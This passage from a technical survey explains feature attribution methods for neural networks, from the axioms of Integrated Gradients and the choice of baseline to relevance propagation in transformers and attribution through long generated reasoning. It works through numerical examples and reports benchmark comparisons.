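The statement about path methods came from a theorem in economics on how to divide the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no user has a negative share. Under those conditions, the only possible methods are averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, and then methods using paths that reverse direction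 also satisfy the axioms. For example, a path for the function x₁x₂ from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) can first go around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to the output of 1, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere on the square.

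To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never turn back, at least for smooth models. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths do not run along kinks. Excluding paths that turn back is not entirely natural, because they can arise in practice when a user applies the method to a network's internal neurons instead of its inputs. A neuron's value can rise and fall while the input moves along the straight line.

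The symmetry axiom restricts a path only when two features equal each other at both the baseline and the input. Otherwise the path can bend, as Lerma and Lucas showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). They concede that their own bent path is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight one. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), a variant that adapts its path to the model to reduce noise, has also been proven to preserve symmetry.

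Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four results that single out Integrated Gradients, using further axioms. *Scale invariance* means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. *Proportionality* makes each score proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. *Symmetric monotonicity* means that if one feature has at least as steep a slope everywhere as another, possibly in a different model, its score per unit of change is at least as high. The *power rule* divides the output of a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of the output of x₁²x₂. The power rule is used with a continuity condition, which requires the scores of a model's polynomial approximations to approach the model's own scores.

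| Methods under comparison | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths without turning back | Symmetry preservation, scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity) |
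| All methods with a baseline, smooth models only | Power rule, continuity |

Each set of axioms includes one that already determines much of how the credit is shared, and a user may reasonably reject that axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a network. They defend the power rule with the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the rule credits x₁ with 100/101 of the output, but setting x₂ to zero also reduces the output to zero. They doubt that there is a single best attribution method and suggest using the axioms to judge where integrated gradients is suitable.

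### A disagreement with Shapley values

The best-known alternative that satisfies the six original axioms is the *Shapley value*, a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features. The two methods give different attributions for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. For the Shapley value, adding x₁ first leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ contributes the whole output. In the other order x₁ does, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

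Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Both are partly right. Changing x₂ from 3 to 2.9 does not change the output, because x₁ is the bottleneck. But setting x₂ to zero reduces the output to zero, so a score of zero from Integrated Gradients does not mean that the feature can be removed without affecting the output.

The straight line has two practical advantages over the Shapley value. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, and even one order takes one run of the model per feature, or 10,000 for a 100-by-100-pixel image. The Shapley value also requires running the model on mixtures such as (1, 0) and (0, 3), in which some features have their real value and others their baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that mixtures unlike anything in the training data distort the scores.

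Integrating along a straight line can produce scores that change abruptly near a kink in the function. For min(x₁, x₂), the scores are (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) but (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the same instability can occur in networks with ReLU or max units. The scores change only gradually if the gradient does.

### Choosing the baseline

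No axiom determines the baseline, and the choice can change the result completely. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (3, 3), a baseline of (2, 0) gives (0, 6), and a baseline of (0, 3) gives (6, 0). The output is zero at all three baselines, and all three sets of scores add up to 6, so checking the sum can't show whether the baseline was a good one. Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should always report its baseline and path, because the scores have no meaning without them.

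The zero scores in this example come from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, just as pixels encoded as 0 do with gradient times input. Lundstrom and colleagues report that one existing remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. An output near zero is not enough on its own, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attribution map. They suggest a black image for image models and vectors of zeros in place of the token embeddings for text models. No real text corresponds to such vectors, but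 they argue that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words, so zero is the natural limit as a word becomes less important.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, also defend the all-zero image. They argue that people who describe a picture tacitly compare it with a black one. But they show that an object detection model still produces boxes and class scores for an entirely black image. If a class has a probability of 0.3 for the black image and 0.9 for the photograph, the attribution scores account for the difference of 0.6, not the full 0.9.

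A black image may also be unlike anything the network saw in training, and so may the half-darkened images along the line. The gradients at these points may not reflect how the network treats real photographs. *Expected Gradients* draws many baselines from the training data and averages the resulting scores, which then sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Software can draw a baseline and a value of α together and compute one gradient for each pair, instead of integrating along a separate line for each baseline. Averaging also reduces the problem of matching values, since a pixel rarely equals its counterpart in every baseline. In the example, averaging over the baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) gives scores of (3, 3). However, the images along each line are now blends of two unrelated photographs, which are no more natural than darkened photographs.

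#### Healthy versions of medical images

In medical images, a dark pixel can be the symptom. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where the disease shows as missing pressure. A baseline of zeros has the same values as the diseased region, so the scores vanish where they should be largest. Geiger and colleagues propose that a baseline should be a medically plausible image that stays close to the patient's own and gives a near-neutral output for the disease.

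To meet these conditions, they generate a healthy version of each image. One generator compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the patient as healthy, and expands the code back into an image. The other adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images, without using the classifier. They tested both on three data sets with annotated diseased regions. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside those regions, so lower is better.

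| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Expected Gradients, 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, by diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, by compression | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best overall, though a blurred image came close on chest X-rays. Making the baseline for the individual patient mattered, because averaging over 50 real images of healthy people left 82, 92 and 74 per cent outside. The gradients also mattered, since subtracting the healthy version from the original without using them left 87 to 97 per cent outside.

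These figures measure agreement with annotations, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues also tried removal tests but found them unsuitable. They took the map from the black baseline and deleted every score outside the annotated region. This should have produced an ideal map, but it did not do well in the tests on any data set, possibly because the classifier uses information outside the region. Another problem is that any pixel the generator leaves unchanged scores zero, even if the classifier uses it. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray and the generator left the label alone, the map would not show the problem.

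#### A language model that knows its baseline

Another solution is to train the model on the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model reconstructs the originals. The model therefore learns that a mask token means there is no information at that position, and a text with some or all of its tokens masked resembles its training inputs. An ordinary language model is not trained to treat a vector of zeros this way.

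The design also constrains the model by routing its predictions through human-readable concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Using the mask token as the baseline means that the model has seen the baseline in training, but it still has not trained on the points along the line from the baseline to the input, such as the point halfway between the embedding of the mask and the embedding of a word.

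### Other paths

A different path might avoid the noisy gradients that can spoil scores along the straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients takes a path that avoids regions with steep slopes, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In the medical comparison by Geiger and colleagues, the guided path with a black baseline gave the same average results as the straight one on every measure and data set, to the precision they report. Changing the baseline affected the results far more.

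*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line from x′ to x but averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn at random from that line. The average can be computed without sampling. A gradient at position α counts only for baselines that lie before it, so if the baselines are drawn uniformly, its weight is α. The result is a single weighted sum that takes as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

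If the noise in the gradients is independent from point to point, the weighting reduces the variance of a score to a third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three simple functions, and found ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. But the scores also shrink. For a linear model they fall to half, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent, so the noise is larger relative to the scores than before. The low weight near the baseline also partly restores the saturation problem. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the score is 0.25 instead of 1. Completeness changes too, with the scores now summing to f(x) minus the average output along the line.

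*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also changes the path, but to account for features that cause others, as when one gene regulates another. The ordinary method ignores these relationships. Suppose a model's output is x₂, and x₂ equals 2x₁ plus a remainder. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 3). The causal version credits x₁ with the 2 units of x₂ that came from it, and gives (2, 1). The user has to supply a graph of which features cause which, and an auxiliary model then learns how strongly.

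On synthetic data with known causal effects, the causal version ranked features as accurately as a causal form of Shapley values did, and took minutes instead of hours. On simulated gene data, it found the regulating genes better than the other methods tested. On real data from cells treated with interferon, where the graph was only approximate, it ranked the relevant regulators higher than Integrated Gradients did.

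The scores remain complete, but they violate the dummy axiom because x₁ scores 2 even though the model does not use it. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for the origin of an effect wants x₁ to get credit, but an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses does not. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attribution should account for such dependencies, and recommend doing so when the aim is to understand the process behind the data.

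### Scores for the bias terms

Input scores have a limit that no baseline or path can remove. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks. They want the scores to reflect local behaviour, meaning that within each linear region they should depend only on that region's weights and bias, not on where in the region the input lies. The plain gradient meets this condition. They also want completeness, in the broad sense that the output can be computed from the scores and the input.

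They prove that input scores cannot in general satisfy both. A linear function of D features has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, but a map has only D scores. With a single feature, for instance, one score would have to encode both the slope and the constant of any line, such as 2x + 1.

Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must violate the local condition. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ once both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two features reverses, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points. They find this counter-intuitive, but the scores correctly describe contribution, because at (1.5, 1.5) most of the output built up in the region where x₂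 has the larger coefficient.

Their way out is to give the biases scores too. Gradient times input already adds up exactly in a ReLU network without biases. A bias behaves like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so the same rule gives

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. These *full gradients* satisfy both conditions and need no baseline. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, the input scores 0.5, the outer constant 1 and the constant inside the ReLU −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. At x = 2, the outer constant scores 1 and everything else 0. That is a correct account of the formula, but it gives the input no credit for having raised the output from 0 to 1.

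Practical networks have many biases, including hidden ones such as the running averages that some layers subtract from their inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret often found the hidden biases to be much larger than the explicit ones. In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a grid, so its scores form a small image. *FullGrad* takes the absolute values of these images, rescales each to between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the photograph and adds them to the map of gradient times input. The result again has one score per pixel, so the impossibility proof still applies. After the rescaling, the scores also no longer add up to the output.

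## Attribution in transformers and over long generated text

Current language models and many image models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an *attention* layer, it computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the results into weights with the softmax, and adds up the other tokens' values in proportion to those weights. *Layer normalisation* rescales each vector to a standard size. Attention and layer normalisation both distort plain gradients.

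### What attention and normalisation do to gradients

In its simplest form, normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) this is 3.54, and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. The gradient-times-input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes as the whole vector scales up, so here they sum to zero. For the first entry of the result, the two inputs score 0.54 and −0.54, although the entry itself is 0.85.

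Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input therefore counts the result twice, as it did for x₁x₂. The softmax also saturates, because the slope of a weight a with respect to its own attention score is a(1 − a). If a token receives 99 per cent of the attention, that slope is about 0.01. The comparison of query and key then looks almost irrelevant in the gradient, although it decided where the attention went.

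Most recent methods leave the forward pass alone and change the derivatives that the backward pass uses.

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* began as a way to score single pixels for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation to transformers, used it to score attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. The procedure treats the target output as an amount of *relevance* to share out. Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a neuron's sum, and the neuron has a relevance of 4, they get 3 and 1. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, an activation function passes its relevance on unchanged, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This *conservation*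 resembles completeness, but the scores add up to the output rather than to a difference from a baseline.

*DeepLIFT* runs the network on both a baseline and the input, and replaces each derivative with the ratio of the change in an operation's output to the change in its input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and a baseline of 0, moving to x = 2 takes the input of the ReLU from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x gives the feature a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score but needs many backward passes instead of one.

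Relevance propagation also takes a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so a developer only has to replace the derivatives of a few operations.

### AttnLRP in one attention block

*AttnLRP* is a set of such replacements for transformers, which Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived from first-order approximations of each operation. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are the single numbers 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5, and suppose that its relevance is also 5. The backward pass then works as follows:

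1. It divides the 5 between the two terms of the sum, which get 3 and 2.
2. It splits each term equally between weight and value. The first token's weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second token's get 1 each. This is also how the Shapley value divides a product when the baseline is zero.
3. It takes the weights' relevance back through the softmax. If xᵢ is the attention score behind weight aᵢ, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight, the score gets xᵢ × (Rᵢ − aᵢ × ΣRⱼ).
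4. It splits the relevance of each attention score equally between the query and the key, because the score is also a product.

Attention scores of 1.1 and 0 would produce these weights. The first score gets a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second gets 0. The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score would move attention from the larger value, 8, to the smaller one. The first token thus gets positive relevance through its value and negative relevance through its attention score.

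The matrix products conserve total relevance, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, but the softmax does not. In the example, a relevance of 2.5 enters the softmax and −0.41 leaves it. The difference goes to a bias term, the constant part of the approximation, and is not assigned to any input. AttnLRP scores therefore need not add up to the model's output.

For normalisation, the same kind of approximation would assign more than 99 per cent of the relevance to the bias term. Achtibat and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant, so that relevance passes through unchanged. For the vector (3, 4), the inputs then score 0.85 and 0 for the first normalised entry. Ali and colleagues introduced this rule as a heuristic in 2022, and Achtibat and colleagues later showed that it follows from an approximation around zero.

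Ali and colleagues also treated the attention weights as constants, which preserves the total score but ignores how the network computed those weights. In the example, the values would get 3 and 2, which add up to the total of 5, and the queries and keys would get nothing. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word therefore gets no credit in that layer.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing input tokens or image patches in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves, so a larger value is better. The text results are for the language model LLaMa 2-7b, and the image results are for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B-16.

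| Method | Film reviews | Next word, Wikipedia | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | −0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

On text, gradient times input did little better than random scores, and propagating relevance through the softmax clearly helped. The image column is weaker evidence for the softmax rule, because AttnLRP also used a rule for linear layers there that favours positive contributions. Adding that linear-layer rule to the method with constant attention weights raised its result from 2.53 to 6.06, which accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's gain over that method.

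AttnLRP takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to the documentation of LXT, an open-source library for the method. Its rules do not suit every transformer. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on seven vision transformers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, but could apply AttnLRP only to ViT-B/16. The other six models use local windows, convolutions or a linear form of attention, so they lack the single attention matrix over the whole image that the paper's version of AttnLRP needed. The gradient methods ran on all seven models.

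### Relevance patching

Researchers who study a model's components run into the same noisy gradients. In *activation patching*, they replace one component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. *Attribution patching* estimates the changes for all components at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient.

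*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activation used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. The method, called *relevance patching*, holds three things constant in the backward pass: the divisor in normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. Where the network multiplies two signals, each gets half the relevance. Like attribution patching, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

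Relevance patching was tested on 100 pairs of sentences such as "After B and A went to the shop, B gave a drink to A", with the two names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. The model has to predict the final name. Across eight language models, relevance patching agreed better with real activation patching than attribution patching did, with the largest gains outside the attention layers. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, which makes the plain gradient useless there, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in a small model, relevance patching identified the relevant components about as faithfully as Integrated Gradients, with less computation. The name test uses only three sentence templates, so its results don't establish how far the improvement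 extends to other tasks.

### Influence through generated text

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the prompt influences the answer partly by influencing that reasoning. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, and the model predicts each one separately. Better derivatives do not solve the attribution problem this creates.

Take the question "Which currency do people use in the country where Mozart was born?" The model first writes "Austria" and then answers "euro". Suppose an attribution method gives these shares of direct influence:

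| Token being explained | "Mozart" | "currency" | "Austria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austria" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "euro" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Attributing only the last token gives "Mozart" a score of zero. If the user then discards the score of "Austria" because it is not in the prompt, "currency" appears to account for the whole answer. Multiplying the influences along the chain passes the score of "Austria" back to the prompt. "Mozart" gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 through "Austria", and "currency" gets 0.3 directly and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 through "Austria", or 0.37 in total. The two scores sum to 1, and "Mozart" now ranks first.

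The gradient of the answer does not include this indirect influence. It passes through the vectors that the network computed at the position of "Austria" but treats the token itself as fixed, even though naming a different composer would have led the model to write a different country.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extend the calculation to texts of any length. They apply an existing attribution method to each generated token, with the prompt and all earlier generated tokens as its inputs. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The result is a table D of direct shares like the one above. The total influence along all chains is then

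D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The squared term covers chains with one intermediate token, the cubed term those with two, and so on. The sum ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

Walker and Ewetz tested this method on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets that require several steps of reasoning. It improved faithfulness by up to 40 per cent on average and by 134 per cent in the best case. The matrix formula adds little computation, but filling in the table takes one attribution for each generated token, so they work with whole sentences instead.

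Both adjustments to the scores discard information. Walker and Ewetz remove negative scores because products of negative numbers make the totals swing between signs and cancel. But a prompt word that counted against the answer then looks irrelevant. Making the shares sum to 1 hides how much a generated token depended on its context. A word that grammar made almost certain passes its full share back to earlier tokens, just as "Austria" does.

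### Attributing a whole span at once

Tracing every token separately becomes impractical for long responses. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, report that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token response one token at a time. Their alternative, *FlashTrace*, uses no gradients and scores each token by how much smaller the vectors it contributes to would be without that contribution.

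FlashTrace is fast because, in attention, the value a token supplies is the same whichever later token attends to it. If three later tokens attend to it with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, its total contribution is 0.7 times its value. So FlashTrace adds up the weights first, then does the compute-intensive vector calculation once for each source token instead of once for each pair of tokens. It can do the same with the whole reasoning text as the target, weighting each reasoning token by its importance for the answer. One such extra step is enough to give "Mozart" 0.63 in the example.

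With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 5,000, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The fastest alternative, *Information Flow Routes*, which traces contributions through the network for one target token at a time, took more than 38 minutes. On a question-answering task, a version of FlashTrace that traced every reasoning token separately was slightly more faithful but took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

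The evidence that FlashTrace's extra step through the reasoning helps is much weaker than the evidence for its speed. Pan and colleagues motivate the step with one prompt, on which an existing method recovered 26 per cent of the input evidence, but less than 10 per cent when the model reasoned at length. But on 100 MoreHopQA questions that require multi-step reasoning, the extra step made almost no difference. The test masks the highest-scored prompt tokens first and averages the remaining probability of the response, so lower is better. FlashTrace scored 0.127 without the step, 0.128 with it, and 0.133 with three such steps. On a stricter version of the test, which also checks the sizes of the token scores, its result improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The test includes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may be poorly suited to detecting influence on the answer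 alone.

### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all response tokens, including the reasoning, as the target output, instead of multiplying influences along a chain. It compares this sum for the real prompt and for a baseline in which an end-of-text token replaces each prompt token to be explained, with the response held fixed. It then divides the difference among the replaced tokens.

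Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace replaces derivatives with ratios of changes. In attention, the weight and the value can change together, so DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the other's average over the two runs. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 5, so their product rises from 0.2 to 3. DeltaTrace credits the change in value with the average weight times 4, or 1.6, and the change in weight with the average value times 0.4, or 1.2. These add up to the full increase of 2.8. A similar rule for the softmax leaves no remainder either, so the scores sum exactly to the difference in log-probability. The scores keep their signs, and users can add them up for a sentence or a passage.

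Like DeepLIFT's ratios, these have the drawback of depending on the network's implementation. With a baseline of zero, they give (1.5, −0.5) for one of the two equivalent networks compared earlier and (2, −1) for the other.

In the example, DeltaTrace would credit "Mozart" for making "Austria" more likely. If the model had also written a remark about opera, DeltaTrace would credit "Mozart" for that too, even though the remark was irrelevant to the currency. The scores therefore explain why the model wrote the whole response, rather than why it gave this particular answer. The difference can be large because, according to *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, only a small fraction of a reasoning text contributes meaningfully to the answer.

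Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. On Qwen3-8B, it did best of seven methods in the masking test on 10 of 13 tasks. Lower scores are better in this test, and on mathematics problems DeltaTrace scored 0.232 against 0.349 for FlashTrace. It did worse than FlashTrace when the model had to retrieve eight separate numbers (0.429 against 0.352). DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used 18.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace. It also runs on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, and it beat FlashTrace there on 9 of the 13 tasks.

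The two papers disagree about the older methods. Both use a task in which the model has to follow assignments such as "X1 = 7" and "X2 = X1" scattered through irrelevant text in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of the relevant text that was among the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.

| Method | Three chains of 2 steps: Pan and colleagues | Three chains of 2 steps: Liang and colleagues | One chain of 4 steps: Pan and colleagues | One chain of 4 steps: Liang and colleagues |
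|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 14 | 81 | 25 | 70 |
| AttnLRP | 21 | 83 | 23 | 71 |
| FlashTrace | 70 | 72 | 76 | 68 |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94 | – | 71 |

AttnLRP is far behind FlashTrace in one paper and ahead of it in the other. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens of the passage, and they used three extra steps for FlashTrace instead of one. The results probably differ because the older methods give high scores to tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question, which push the evidence out of the top 10 per cent. If so, much of FlashTrace's original lead came from which tokens were ranked. On another task, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 examples, DeltaTrace in 41 and FlashTrace in 36.

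All these prompts are short by current standards. Pan and colleagues used 1,024-token prompts in their main retrieval tests, so the results provide little evidence about book-length prompts.

### Images as part of the prompt

Models that reason about pictures split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found that existing methods rank these patches too low, behind option letters and even punctuation. One reason is that a patch may influence the answer through many intermediate words. In one example, the evidence was a police officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the strongest chain of influence moved it to 51st, and adding up all chains moved it to 2nd.

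Their method, *VTRACE*, adds up the chains with a formula much like that of Walker and Ewetz, except that the user chooses a factor that sets the weight of longer chains. It then corrects the balance between image and text by masking the image, the text and both. Suppose the log-probability of the response falls by 6 when the image is masked, by 10 when the text is masked and by 12 when both are. The image's share is the average of its effect when the text is present, 6, and its effect when the text is already masked, 12 − 10 = 2. This average is 4, a third of 12, so the method rescales the image patches' scores to sum to a third of the total.

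On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE reduced the result of the masking test by 18 per cent when image and text tokens competed in one ranking. The correction and the test both use the probability of the response, which should help VTRACE on this test. But the correction cannot change the order of patches within an image, and VTRACE also had the best (lowest) result on MMStar when the test masked only patches (0.352, against 0.384 for AttnLRP). *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* reduces the computation by training a predictor that estimates the effect of each image region from the model's attention while the model is still generating text.

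### Diffusion language models

A *diffusion language model* starts with masked positions and fills them in over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right, so attribution can show when a prompt token mattered as well as how much. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply Integrated Gradients separately at each step and layer. The target output is the log-probability of the text the model is producing. The path runs from the layer's activations with the prompt hidden by a mask, which serve as the baseline, to its activations with the prompt visible. By completeness, the scores sum to the change in log-probability from inserting the prompt at that step.

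They used a model with 24 layers and 64 steps, and approximated each integral with 12 gradients. Covering every layer and step would take 18,432 gradients for one example, even though the model is small by current standards.

They used the scores mainly to check hypotheses before running more demanding experiments. In one task, the model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it answered "yes" too often. This might have been because it used the prompt at different depths for "yes" and "no", but the attribution for both answers was centred just above layer 7, which counts against that explanation. In another task, the model had to follow a chain of facts among irrelevant ones. When it answered correctly, the positive scores were concentrated on the facts in the chain. When it answered wrongly, they were concentrated on the facts it cited in its own text, but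 where those differed from the correct chain, the scores did not distinguish the cited facts from the correct ones.

When the method masks the prompt, it keeps the words generated in earlier steps. If the prompt determined one of those words, and that word now determines the rest of the sentence, the current step's scores omit the prompt's influence through that word, just as attribution of "euro" alone omits "Mozart".

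## Turning raw gradients into comparable scores

The gradient contains three derivatives for each pixel of a colour photograph and may contain thousands for each token of a text. To produce a heatmap or highlighted text, software has to combine these derivatives into one score per feature, handle negative scores, and rescale the result. Each step can change which features look important, even though the model and its gradient stay the same.

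### One score per feature

Suppose that token embeddings have only two entries. The table shows four ways to reduce the gradient to one number per token.

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | Sum | Dot product | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (3, −4) | (1, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| film | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.41 |

The sum adds the entries of the gradient. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the embedding before adding, so it is gradient times input for the whole token. The L1 norm adds the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both norms rank "superb" first, while the sum and the dot product, the only two that keep a sign, rank "film" first.

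Summing the entries of a plain gradient is hard to justify. The sum measures what would happen if every entry of the embedding rose by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any sensible change to a word. It also depends on arbitrary details of the model. A developer could flip the sign of the second entry in every embedding and adjust the next layer to match without changing any outputs, but the sum for "superb" would change from −1 to 7, and the sum for "film" from 2 to 0. The dot product and both norms would stay the same. Summing makes sense for Integrated Gradients because its entries already include the distance from the baseline, so their sum gives the token's contribution and preserves completeness.

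Many papers use the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of entries and has the same problem. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies used either the mean or the L2 norm. The same name can also refer to different formulas. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) omits the square root from its formula for the L2 norm, which keeps the ranking but turns a threefold difference into a ninefold one. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry, then takes the L2 norm of the products. This removes the sign and gives "superb" 3.6 and "film" 2.2, the reverse of their ranking by dot product.

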